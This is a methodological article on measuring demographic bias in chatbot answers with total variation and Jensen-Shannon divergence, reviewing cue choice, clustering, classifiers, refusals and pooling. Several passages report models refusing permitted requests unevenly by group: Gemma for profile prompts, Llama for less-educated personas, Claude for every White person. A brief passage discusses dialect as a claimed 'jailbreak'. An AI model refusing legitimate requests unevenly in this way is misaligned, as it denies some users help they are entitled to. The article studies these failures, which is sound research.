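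Another method is to fix the wording of the request and let everything else vary. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a study in which 800 people put the same questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their own chat interfaces. The results differed meaningfully from those of standard tests, in which the model has no information about the user. This method captures the effect of whatever the chatbot has stored about real people, but it can't show which stored detail caused the difference.

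### Does the choice of cue change the result?

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They took 501 of Kearney and colleagues' questions about health, salaries and the law, and varied details such as the city to get 14,440 basic prompts. They then signalled the user's group through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements, which produced 14.8 million prompts. They tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B.

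For each basic prompt, they subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one. This gave each cue a list of shifts, one per prompt, and they calculated how strongly these lists correlated. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White users under the same cue, but about 0.66 for the same group under different cues. Names and explicit statements correlated fairly well, at 0.84, while dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49. Which answers changed therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled.

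The two groups could have received substantially different answers despite the correlation of 0.98. If a model recommended $5,000 less to Black users for every job, the correlation would be 1.

Sample size may also explain part of the contrast between 0.98 and 0.66. Each basic prompt has 100 Black names from each list but only one dialect translation, and the open models answered each version three times. If half of a model's answers are yes, random variation gives the average a standard error of 29 percentage points for three answers and 3 points for 300. This noise lowers the correlation between the dialect shifts and the other shifts. Noise in the answers without a cue raises the correlations, because the same noise enters every list of shifts.

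Tonneau and colleagues measured the size and direction of the race gap by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so that 1 means parity. They calculated this ratio for each cue in nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The direction of the gender gap also reversed between cues in eight of nine combinations.

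Some of these reversals are small. LLaMA's legal advice counts as one, but its ratios run only from 0.950 to 1.000, or from a gap to practically none. Across all nine cells, the race ratios lie between 0.92 and 1.08. The cue itself often made more difference. For example, GPT-5.2 answered yes to 72% of the health questions in one condition and 92% in another.

They also estimated how often an audit with a single cue would mislead. In each cell, they took the most common verdict among the cues as the reference, and a single cue disagreed with it in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They describe this as getting the direction wrong, but one possible verdict is parity, so some of the disagreements are about whether there is a gap. The three lists of names count as separate cues and nearly always agree with one another, so they strongly influence the most common verdict. This may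 be one reason names rarely disagree with it. Dialect disagreed with it in six of the nine cells for race, and earlier conversations in five.

### What a cue carries

Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. First, some cues signal the group much more strongly than others. They tested this by asking each model to classify the user as Black, White or unknown from the prompts with Black cues. Second, cues differ in the language that comes with them, which they summarized with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a measure of reading difficulty based on word and sentence length. Prompts without a cue have an average grade of 6.1.

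| Cue | Classified as Black by LLaMA-3.1 | By OLMo2 | By GPT-5.2 | Change in reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% | +1.6 |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% | −0.7 |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% | +4.5 to +5.1 |

The models almost never classified users as Black from their earlier conversations, so finding no difference in advice with this signal can't show that a model treats Black and White users alike once it has identified their race. Tonneau and colleagues caution that a model's guess about a user in a separate test is only indirect evidence of what affects its advice.

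Both explanations have some support. In a regression, the race the model guessed significantly predicted its answers in seven of nine cells, and in those cells it had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it guessed the user was Black rather than White, compared with $238 for the cue. Reading grade significantly predicted the answers in all nine cells. OLMo2's results show that wording can matter without any recognition of race. It never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 in the three tasks.

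Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their dialect comparison. They compare Black names with White names, but for dialect their White reference is standard English without any cue. The dialect gap therefore includes any effect of departing from standard English, whatever the user's race. They argue that a White dialect would also signal region or class, and that LLaMA and OLMo2 already classify nearly all unmarked prompts as coming from White users. GPT-5.2 classifies such users as unknown, so the second argument doesn't apply to it. Adding a regional dialect not associated with Black speakers would help to separate the effect of race from the effect of nonstandard English, even if it also signalled region and class.

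### Dialect against stated identity

Haq and Saldías (2026) compared dialect with explicit profiles in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They took 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics, originally from Wikipedia, and asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to respond in one sentence. Each opening had six versions. Three began with a profile of a sales executive who was a Black, White or Singaporean man. The other three had no profile and gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or standard English. This produced 26,628 responses.

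Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rates were as follows.

| Group | Profile | Wording only |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| White | 20.7% | 4.5% (standard English) |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | 0.8% |

The profile column gives the cleanest comparison because its prompts differ by only one word. Gemma refused the Black user about eight percentage points more often than the White user, which is a total variation distance (TV) of 0.08 between the two users' distributions over "refused" and "answered". When dialect signalled the user's group, the gap was about one percentage point.

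Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safety training. The table supports this only for Singlish. Gemma refused prompts in African American English slightly more often than the same prompts in standard English, and the large fall from 28.9% to 5.4% occurs when the profile is removed. Also, 97.8% of the refusals were replies such as requests for the full prompt, which are understandable when the prompt is half a sentence. Haq and Saldías count these replies as refusals because the user doesn't get what they asked for. The unequal rates are a real difference in service, but they are weak evidence about safety filters.

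The dialect column is also hard to interpret because each dialect has only one wording, and a different sentence in the same dialect might have given a different rate. The African American English version opens with "Yo" and asks for help, which the standard English version doesn't do. Haq and Saldías checked their wording against linguistic descriptions but did not have native speakers write it.

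Their results on tone also reverse between cues. They used a classifier to estimate how negatively each response portrayed its subject, compared with the Wikipedia original. With a profile, responses to the Singaporean user were 0.008 less negative than responses to the White user, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Singlish, they were 0.016 more negative. Responses to Black users shifted in the same direction, from 0.005 less negative to 0.006 more negative.

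### From the cue to the group

Even a precise estimate of a cue's effect is not yet a difference between groups, because only some members of a group supply the cue. Suppose that a dialect appears in a share *q* of one group's prompts and a share *r* of the other's, and that responses depend on nothing else. If C is the response distribution with the dialect and B the distribution without it, the two groups' distributions are *q*C + (1 − *q*)B and *r*C + (1 − *r*)B. Subtracting one from the other leaves (*q* − *r*)(C − B), so

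TV between the groups = |*q* − *r*| × TV between C and B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing in the dialect lowers a user's chance of being told by a chatbot to see a doctor by 10 percentage points, and that the dialect appears in 20% of Black users' prompts and 1% of White users' prompts. The gap between the groups is then 0.19 × 10 = 1.9 points, which understates the 10-point effect on people who write in the dialect.

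### A procedure

No single cue is both realistic and free of other information, so the evaluator should use several and find out what each one carries.

1. Write down the request and every fact that bears on the answer. Ask a specialist whether the right answer could depend on the user's group, as Kearney and colleagues did for medical questions.
2. Choose at least three kinds of cue, including those that the chatbot really receives. A chatbot with a memory may have a name and earlier conversations to go on, while one without an account may have only the wording of the prompt.
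3. Prepare many versions of each cue: dozens of names, several phrasings of a statement and more than one translation. Collect the same number of responses for each cue, so that one doesn't look more erratic than another merely because its sample is smaller.
4. Check what each cue carries. Ask the model in a separate session to guess the user's group, and compare the prompts' length, reading grade and formality. For reworded requests, show both versions to several people who know the dialect and ask whether the same reply would answer both.
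5. Run the request without a cue, and also with an irrelevant one, such as a stored note that the user prefers metric units. Weeber and colleagues asked models to judge who was at fault in personal disputes, and found that adding any cue at all lowered agreement with human verdicts by up to seven percentage points. For dialect, the equivalent is a second wording in standard English, which shows how much divergence ordinary rewording produces.
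6. Calculate D(*t*) separately for each cue and report every result along with the range, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend. Give the underlying shares too, since TV alone would hide a reversal between cues.

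## Sorting free-text responses into categories that can be counted

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 cover letters for women and 100 for men. Probably no two of the 200 letters match word for word. If every distinct text is its own category, each letter appears in only one group's sample, so TV is 1 and JSD is 1 bit, the maximum for both. The evaluator would get the same result from 200 letters written for one user and split at random into two piles.

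To get a meaningful number, the evaluator has to put letters that differ only in unimportant ways into the same category. Several methods can do this, and the choice of method determines which differences count as unimportant, even if the evaluator hasn't thought about it.

### Forcing a short answer

The simplest way to get countable responses is to ask for a yes, a no or a number, as Kearney and colleagues did. However, people who ask a chatbot about a cough rarely request a one-word reply, and restricting the answer can also change how the model responds. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) gave language models two sets of questions about people described in a short text. GPT-4o mini often chose "unknown" in the set that offered it, but tended to choose the woman in the set where the only options were two people.

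A forced choice can reveal a leaning that the model's ordinary replies would rarely show. That is useful for studying the model, but it may overstate the difference users experience.

Some models also fail to follow the required format. When Jeong and colleagues asked models to fill in a blank in a sentence, the share of unusable replies ranged from 0.14% for GPT-4o mini to 85% for the base version of Gemma 3 4B.

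### Extracting attributes and assigning labels

The evaluator can instead let the model write freely, then extract one attribute from each reply, such as the recommended job. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with attributes such as religion and socioeconomic status, and compares groups using Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).

In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages. A second language model then listed the adjectives describing each main character, along with settings and cultural references. The researchers used JSD to compare the adjectives in stories about boys with those in stories about girls. Two annotators checked 800 stories and found that the text clearly or partly supported 85.6% of the extracted traits. The annotators' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.618,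 where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This check did not cover traits that the second model missed.

The smallest of the three story-writing models, Llama-3.2-1B, showed almost no gender difference. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its generic stories and limited vocabulary, not to better treatment of girls. Low divergence can occur when everyone gets the same poor response.

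For advice, the evaluator can write the categories in advance and have a classifier or a judge model (a language model that labels text) assign each reply to one. Labeling errors that are equally common for both groups make the measured gap between them too small. If the judge mislabels 10% of replies in each of two categories, a true gap of 20 percentage points is measured as 16.

Errors that depend on the group are worse because they can create a gap where none exists. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models label texts that differed only in a name or in dialect. On average, the models called a person with a Black name aggressive 1.2 percentage points more often than a person with a White name. They judged texts in African American English to have a professional tone 77 percentage points less often than the same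 content in standard English, although this figure comes from only 15 pairs of texts.

A chatbot's reply often repeats the user's name and may imitate the user's dialect, so the evaluator should replace names with a placeholder before the judge sees the replies. The evaluator can also test the judge by giving it two versions of the same reply that differ only in the group's names or dialect, since any difference in the labels must then come from the judge.

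### Embedding, clustering and counting

Clustering sorts replies without predefined categories. An embedding model converts each reply into a list of numbers, and replies with similar meanings should get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then uses these numbers to divide the replies into *k* clusters, and the evaluator counts how many of each group's replies are in each cluster. Zhong and colleagues use the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 and four clusters. They cluster all groups' replies together, which is essential because otherwise cluster 1 could contain different kinds of replies for women and men.

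The following invented replies to a question about a cough have only two coordinates each, whereas real embeddings have hundreds.

| Group | Reply | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | See a doctor today. | (9, 1) |
| A | Get that cough checked today. | (8, 1) |
| A | Rest and drink warm tea. | (1, 8) |
| B | See a doctor if it persists. | (8, 3) |
| B | If it lasts another week, see a doctor. | (9, 3) |
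| B | Try honey and plenty of rest. | (2, 8) |

To make two clusters, k-means starts with two centres, for instance at the positions of "See a doctor today" and "See a doctor if it persists". It assigns every reply to the nearer centre, so the two "today" replies go to the first and the other four to the second. The centres then move to the average positions of their replies, (8.5, 1) and (5, 5.5). Both of group B's doctor replies are now nearer to the first centre, so they switch. The centres move to (8.5, 2) and (1.5, 8), and no reply switches after that.

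One cluster now contains all the advice to see a doctor, and the other contains all the home remedies. Each group has two replies in the first cluster and one in the second, so TV and JSD are both zero, even though the chatbot told only group A to see a doctor today.

With three clusters, the result depends on where the centres start. If they start at "See a doctor today", "See a doctor if it persists" and the reply about tea, the algorithm separates the urgent advice from the conditional advice, giving a TV of 0.67 and a JSD of 0.67 bits. If they start at the two "today" replies and the reply about tea, it produces two doctor clusters that each contain one urgent and one conditional reply, and TV is zero again.

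Software usually tries many starting points and keeps the clusters with the smallest sum of squared distances between replies and their cluster centres. Here the sum is 1.5 for the first solution and 4.5 for the second, so the software would keep the first. Zhong and colleagues try 50 starting points each time, repeat the procedure with five random seeds and average the results.

### Merging categories can only hide a difference

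The example illustrates the rule that merging categories can never raise the true TV or JSD. For TV, the reason is that the differences in the merged categories add up, and differences in opposite directions cancel. If *a* and *b* are the categories,

|(P(a) − Q(a)) + (P(b) − Q(b))| ≤ |P(a) − Q(a)| + |P(b) − Q(b)|

Group A gets urgent advice 67 percentage points more often than group B and conditional advice 67 points less often. If both kinds of advice are counted in a single "see a doctor" category, the two differences add up to zero.

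Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, show that the KL divergence between two distributions of whole texts equals the divergence between their cluster shares plus the average divergence within clusters. The second part can't be negative, and cluster counts leave it out, so they can understate the total divergence. JSD is an average of two KL divergences, so it can be split in the same way. With two clusters in the cough example, the divergence between clusters is zero and all 0.67 bits are within the doctor cluster.

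A small divergence may therefore mean that the groups get similar replies, or that the categories hide the difference. Reading and comparing the groups' replies within the same cluster is the most direct way to find out. For medical advice, differences in urgency, conditions and warnings are especially worth looking for.

More categories are not always better, because the rule concerns true distributions. With a limited sample, very fine categories bring back the problem of the cover letters. According to *MAUVE* (2021), which introduced a k-means-based score for comparing machine-written with human text, too few clusters make distributions look closer than they are, while too many leave many clusters empty and make all distributions look equally far apart.

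### Clusters based on tone, length or dialect

Clusters can also exaggerate a difference in substance by separating replies that give the same advice in different styles. Pimentel and colleagues tested which features of text k-means clusters of GPT-2 embeddings capture. Cluster membership helped predict whether a review was positive or negative, even when they built the clusters from ordinary web pages. Cutting texts to a third of their length affected the divergence more than deleting every "a", "an" and "the". A chatbot that is more cheerful or briefer with one group could therefore produce a large divergence even if it recommends the same thing to everyone.

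Dialect may be less of a problem for embeddings. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) used an embedding model to measure the similarity between sentences in standard American English and their versions in other American dialects. In all five dialect conditions, the pairs were more similar than control pairs in which the second sentence was an altered or translated version. Dialect could still affect the clusters, because k-means always returns as many clusters as the evaluator requests. If every reply says to see a doctor today, the algorithm has to split the replies by other differences, and the largest may be that some replies echo the user's dialect.

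One remedy is to measure style and substance separately. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) sent Spanish requests for advice under different names and separately measured the replies' language (such as length and sentence structure), stance and framing, and content. Another remedy is to summarize each reply's advice in one plain line and embed the summary instead of the reply, although the model that writes the summaries needs the same checks as a model used as a judge.

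A third option is to group replies by logical entailment instead of distance. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026), which compares models that answer questions about images, links two responses only if a language model judges that each implies the other. "See a doctor today" and "See a doctor if it persists" should then stay apart, while "Get that cough checked today" could join the first. This method requires many comparisons, since 200 replies make 19,900 pairs and each pair has to be checked in both directions. It can also group replies that differ, because *VISTA* puts all connected responses in one cluster. If A matches B and B matches C, then A and C end up together even if they don't match each other.

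### Varying the settings

Since no setting is clearly correct, the evaluator should repeat the analysis with several and report the range of results.

The number of clusters matters most when it changes along with the sample size. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, computed the MAUVE score for one model and one dataset, using the standard choice of one cluster for every ten samples. The score still hadn't settled at 5,000 samples. An evaluator who compares two pairs of groups should therefore use the same number of replies and clusters for both. For a few hundred short replies, it is reasonable to try 3, 5, 10 and 20 clusters, but the evaluator should pick the main setting before seeing the results, to avoid choosing whichever number gives the largest gap.

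JSD scores can be compared only if they also use the same clusters. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) calculated JSD between the topics of texts about queer and non-queer people. They caution against comparing the scores across models or situations, because they identified the topics separately for each. To compare how differently two chatbots treat groups, an evaluator should first cluster both chatbots' replies together.

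Changing the embedding model tests whether the result depends on how one model measures similarity. Some embeddings barely reflect part of a text. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced random words near the beginning of texts, MAUVE failed to detect the change. By default, MAUVE represents a text by a language model's internal state at the end of the text. An evaluator using such an embedding could miss that only one group's replies open with "Call an ambulance".

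Repeating the analysis with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on the starting points. The average over seeds is a fair summary, but it hides cases like the cough example, where one start gives 0.67 and another gives zero. If the gap appears only with certain seeds or one embedding model, the evaluator should read the replies before drawing any conclusion.

### Refusals and "unknown" answers

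Frequent refusals can make a divergence small. Jeong and colleagues found that JSD between models was uniformly low on the questions that allowed "unknown", because so many answers fell into that one category. It was higher on the forced-choice questions, though still rarely above 0.3. They compared models with one another, but the arithmetic is the same for groups of users. If a share *u* of both groups' replies is "unknown", then

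D for all replies = (1 − *u*) × D for the remaining replies

This holds for both TV and JSD. If TV is 0.50 among replies that give an answer, but 90% of all replies are "unknown", the overall TV is only 0.05. Both values are correct, but 0.05 describes the difference across all the replies users get, while 0.50 covers only those that give an answer.

Discarding the refusals can hide an even larger difference. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer a questionnaire about stigma in the role of people with stated characteristics. The model refused for 61.2% of those who had not finished high school and 4.2% of those with some college education. With "refused" and "answered" as the only categories, the TV between the two groups is 0.57. Dropping the refusals would remove this difference and most of the less educated group's sample.

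Evaluators should therefore keep refusals as a category, publish each group's refusal rate, and also calculate D for the remaining replies. If the model refuses one group's hardest questions, the remaining replies cover different questions for each group, so this second calculation should include only questions that the model answered for both groups.

A single category for all unhelpful responses would be too coarse. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counts refusals, partial refusals and compliance separately. Requests for more information should also have their own category, as should "it depends", which may be the best answer available.

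Keyword filters don't reliably find refusals. Jeong and colleagues tried to filter out refusals before measuring the sentiment of completed sentences, but the models phrased them in too many ways. The remaining refusals inflated the counts of neutral and negative completions. One reply classified as negative was an objection that the question promotes harmful stereotypes, which criticizes the question rather than the group it mentions.

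### Guessing the group from the response

The evaluator can train a classifier to predict which group each reply was written for, instead of sorting the replies into categories. If it predicts better than chance on replies it wasn't trained on, the groups' response distributions differ.

In *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) used this method to test three small open models as library assistants: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B. They wrote emails from invented library users. Questions to academic libraries included how a university's sports teams got their name, and questions to public libraries included how to upload a résumé. The name in the signature was the only cue to the user's sex and race or ethnicity. They drew first names from records of American baby names and surnames from the census, with equal numbers for each of the 12 combinations. Each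 model answered 2,500 emails in each setting, in five runs of 500.

One study represented each reply by the weighted frequencies of 50 common content words, after removing titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.". It trained three types of classifier to predict the user's group from four runs and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each run had served as the test set. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) had introduced the same approach with a larger vocabulary.

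For race and ethnicity, none of the 18 results differed significantly from chance, which is 16.7% with six groups. The largest margin was 3.09 percentage points. For sex, where chance is 50%, the only significant results were for Llama's academic replies, where two of the three classifiers beat chance, by 3.64 and 5.76 points. The only word that met Wang and colleagues' criteria for a notable difference was "dear". Llama began 66.1% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men with "Dear" and the user's name.

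They left users' names in the replies, which could have made the classifiers more accurate. The effect was probably small, because few individual names would be among the 50 most frequent words.

The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on TV. With two equally common groups, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, and no real classifier can do better than that. Rearranging gives

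TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) derives the same bound from the classifier's error rate. Llama's best result, 55.76%, implies a TV of at least 0.12 between its replies to women and to men. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) interprets this kind of bound as the minimum fraction of samples that point to a difference.

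Someone who guessed "woman" whenever a reply began with "Dear" would be right 58.9% of the time (½ × 66.1% + ½ × 51.6%), which puts TV at 0.18 or more. This bound is higher than those from all three classifiers, although the rule has a slight advantage because it is tested on the same replies in which Wang and colleagues found the word. A classifier's bound can evidently be well below the true TV.

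The classifier must be tested on replies it wasn't trained on. A flexible classifier can memorize 200 unique letters and the group each one belongs to, then score 100% on them even if the chatbot treats everyone identically. On new letters, it would average 50%. Accuracy measured on a limited number of new replies is still uncertain, so the evaluator should subtract a margin of error before applying the formula. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For one test on 500 replies, the margin is 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. An accuracy of 55.76% would then show only that TV is at least about 0.005.

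A classifier accuracy near 50% doesn't show that the groups get equivalent replies. Counts of 50 words don't capture word order or whether a reply is correct, so Wang and colleagues describe their test as a first screen. They also removed common function words, and standard lists of these include "if" and "not", which can reverse a piece of advice. Conversely, a classifier may succeed because of trivial differences in wording. Ghosal and colleagues trained one on texts about queer and non-queer people, with all identity terms removed, and also compared topics because of this weakness. They found differences in substance. For example, simulated medical consultations turned disproportionately to sexual health or gender transition when the patient was queer.

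A classifier can also test whether the evaluator's categories leave out differences between groups. The evaluator trains it to predict the user's group using only replies labelled "see a doctor", with equal numbers from each group. If those replies don't differ between groups, the classifier should do no better than chance. If it does better, the words it relies on show what the category leaves out. This might be a trivial difference, such as a greeting, or an important one, such as telling one group more often to see a doctor "today".

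## Combining many tasks and many groups

An evaluator who tests a chatbot on 50 tasks with four groups of users has six pairs of groups to compare on each task, which gives 300 divergences. The two main ways to combine the tasks are the pooled divergence defined earlier and a task-by-task divergence, which compares the groups within each task and then averages the results. For the same responses, one of these can be 0 while the other is 1.

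### When the groups ask different things

Suppose a chatbot answers yes to one question 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, whoever asks. Group A asks the first question in 80% of cases and the second in 20%, and group B does the opposite. Their overall shares of yes answers are

Group A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Group B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The pooled TV is 0.48 and the pooled JSD is 0.17 bits, even though the chatbot treats every group the same. These differences come entirely from the groups asking different things.

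In the best-known real case, described in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants in 1973, although most of the departments in the paper's example admitted women at a higher rate than men. The overall rate for women was lower because they more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

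The pooled figure is still informative. If a chatbot refuses half of all questions about contraception, and women ask most of them, then women get more refusals overall. This matters to them even if the chatbot would refuse a man who asked the same question just as often. But the difference comes from the chatbot's policy on contraception, and an evaluator who reads it as a reaction to the user's gender will misidentify the cause.

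An evaluator who knows what each group asks can check whether that could explain the whole gap. For TV,

pooled TV ≤ average task-by-task TV + TV between the groups' task mixes

where the average can use either group's mix. In the example, the task mixes differ by 0.60, which is more than enough to account for a pooled TV of 0.48. If the pooled TV had been 0.70, the groups must have received different responses to at least one of the questions.

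### When differences cancel

Pooling can also hide a difference completely. In the earlier example, two questions are equally common, and the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. If a model always answers correctly for one group and incorrectly for the other, the pooled TV is 0, but the task-by-task TV is 1.

When both groups have the same task mix, errors from pooling always go in this direction. Let w(*t*) be the share of task *t*, and let P and Q be the two groups' response distributions. The pooled difference in the probability of response *y* is the weighted sum of the differences within tasks, and the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values:

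|Σₜ w(*t*) (P(*y* | *t*) − Q(*y* | *t*))| ≤ Σₜ w(*t*) |P(*y* | *t*) − Q(*y* | *t*)|

Adding this up over all responses and halving both sides gives

pooled TV ≤ Σₜ w(*t*) TV(*t*)

The two sides are equal only if, for each response, the difference between the groups does not go in opposite directions on any two tasks. The same inequality holds for every f-divergence, including JSD (*f-divergences and their applications in lossy compression and bounding generalization error*, 2022).

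Pooling can lower JSD even when the groups differ in the same direction on every task. Suppose a chatbot recommends a lawyer to 50% of group A and 60% of group B on one task, and to 0% and 10% on another. The pooled shares are 25% and 35%, so TV is 0.10 whether it is averaged across tasks or computed on the pooled replies. JSD averages 0.030 bits across the two tasks but is only 0.009 bits when pooled. On the second task, only group B users are told to see a lawyer, so that recommendation reveals the user's group. Pooling mixes it with recommendations from the first task, which reveal little about the group.

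Clustering replies from different tasks together can hide differences between groups. If the evaluator sorts the replies to four unrelated requests into four clusters, the replies will probably differ most in subject matter, and each cluster may contain only the replies to one request. Groups that made the same requests would then have identical cluster shares, even if they received different advice. Clustering each task's replies separately is safer.

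The label-free definition from Zhong and colleagues conditions on the group and ignores the task, which limits what it can show. If the task mixes are equal, a large pooled divergence is good evidence that the model responds differently to the same requests, and the average difference within tasks is at least as large. A small pooled divergence doesn't rule out large differences within tasks. If the mixes are unequal or unknown, the pooled divergence is weak evidence of how the model treats the groups, whether it is large or small. In their label-free experiment, Zhong and colleagues kept the mixes equal by giving each group five rewordings of every base prompt.

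### Matching, reweighting and comparing within tasks

The simplest remedy is to give every group the same tasks the same number of times. An evaluator who writes the prompts can always do this, but it is rarely possible with logs of real conversations, because the users chose what to ask.

The usual substitute is reweighting, in which the evaluator calculates each group's response shares within each task, then averages them using the same task mix for both groups. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* does this for Berkeley by weighting each department by its combined number of male and female applicants. In the two-question example, weighting both questions equally gives each group 50% yes answers and removes the false gap of 0.48.

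The choice of mix affects the result whenever the gap varies between tasks. If group A gets yes 90% of the time on the first question and group B 70%, with no difference on the second, the reweighted gap is 16 percentage points under group A's mix and 4 points under group B's. Reweighting can also give a few replies a lot of influence. If group B asked the first question only ten times and the common mix gives it a weight of one half, changing any one of those replies moves the group's overall share of yes replies by 5 points. If group B never asked the first question, it has no replies to reweight for that question.

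Someone also has to sort the prompts into tasks, and if a task is broad, the groups may still ask different questions within it. Under "medical questions", for example, one group may ask mostly about coughs and another about chest pain. Reweighting also pools the responses, so differences in opposite directions can still cancel out.

Measuring divergence task by task also solves the cancellation problem, but the average should be reported with a measure of spread. An average TV of 0.05 over 20 tasks could mean a gap of 0.05 on every task, or no gap on 19 tasks and completely different responses on the last. The evaluator should publish the value for each task, or at least the median and the few highest values, with the tasks they came from. Signed differences are also useful because, like Kearney and colleagues' bias score, they show whether the gaps are consistently in one direction.

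Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, show that an average can conceal a decline in accuracy. They trained three small open models to give less gender-biased answers, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, including age, religion and disability. Half of the questions don't give enough information, so the correct answer is "unknown". Accuracy over all questions improved for most attributes, but on the questions with too little information, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. These questions have an answer key, but averages of divergences can conceal a change for the worse in the same way.

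### Summarizing many pairs of groups

The number of pairs grows from 6 with four groups to 66 with twelve. Zhong and colleagues print the whole matrix for their four subgroups. This is the best choice for a handful of groups, because every shorter summary discards information.

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* shows how much the summaries can disagree. The study asked four models from 2024 to describe a person and list the person's politics, religion, sexual orientation and social class. (This measures bias toward the person described rather than the user, but the arithmetic is the same.) When the prompt stated the person's ethnicity, GPT-4o mini described all 150 White, Black and Hispanic people as Christian. It described 49 of the 50 Asian people as Buddhist and one as unaffiliated. The pattern is obvious in the matrix, where JSD is 1 bit for the three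 pairs that include the Asian group and 0 for the other three. Other summaries of the same data follow.

| Summary | JSD in bits | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pair | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the six pairs | 0.50 | 1 |
| All four groups at once | 0.81 | 2 |
| White, Black or Hispanic group against the pool of all four | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Asian group against the pool of all four | 0.55 | 0.55 |

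The third row uses a version of JSD that works for any number of groups. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) defines it as the average KL divergence of each group's distribution from the mean of all the groups' distributions. Its maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, so a value for four groups can't be compared directly with a value for two.

### The largest pair, averaged over attributes

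*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* itself takes the largest JSD between any two groups for gender, for ethnicity and for age, then averages the three. Its scores with explicitly stated groups and with names are:

| | Religion, stated | Religion, names | Politics, stated | Politics, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.677 | 0.470 | 0.598 | 0.105 |
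| GPT-4o mini | 0.687 | 0.352 | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.701 | 0.342 | 0.350 | 0.047 |
| Command R+ | 0.449 | 0.279 | 0.423 | 0.066 |

GPT-4o mini's average score of 0.687 for religion hides the fact that gender made almost no difference. The separate scores, calculated from the published shares, are about 0.06 for gender, 1 for ethnicity and 1 for age, where every baby boomer was Christian and every millennial was unaffiliated.

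Claude's 0.598 for politics is more misleading. It is the average of 0 for gender, 1 for ethnicity and 0.79 for age. Most of the age figure comes from Claude giving 90% of baby boomers conservative views. The 1 for ethnicity comes from refusals, not from differences in political views. Claude refused every request to describe a White person, and described everyone as liberal when the prompt didn't specify an ethnicity. Counting refusals as a category is right, but this average makes them look like a political stereotype.

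The score also doesn't show whether a pattern has weakened or reversed. When names replaced stated groups, GPT-4o mini's religion score fell by about half, but the White group went from 100% Christian to 4% Christian and 80% Jewish. The names used for this group were those most specific to White babies in New York City, so the models were probably responding to Jewish names.

A maximum also tends to come out too high by chance, especially with only 50 texts per group.

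With several tasks and several groups, finding the largest difference between groups on each task and then averaging can give a different result from averaging first. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) subtracts the lowest group's decision rate from the highest group's within each scenario, which for a yes-or-no decision is the largest TV between any two groups. *Silenced Biases* (2025) takes a similar maximum for each subject a model responds to, then aggregates over subjects. Suppose there are three tasks and three groups, and on each task a different group has a TV of 0.30 from the other two, which match each other. The average of the maxima is 0.30, but no pair of groups has an average TV above 0.20. A high average of maxima therefore doesn't mean that the same group is treated differently on every task.

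### Each group against everyone

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, compared users by language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for advice on universities, travel destinations and cities to move to, in English, Japanese, Chinese, French, German and Korean. The models scored each option out of 10. For each language, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the scores in that language and the scores in all languages combined.

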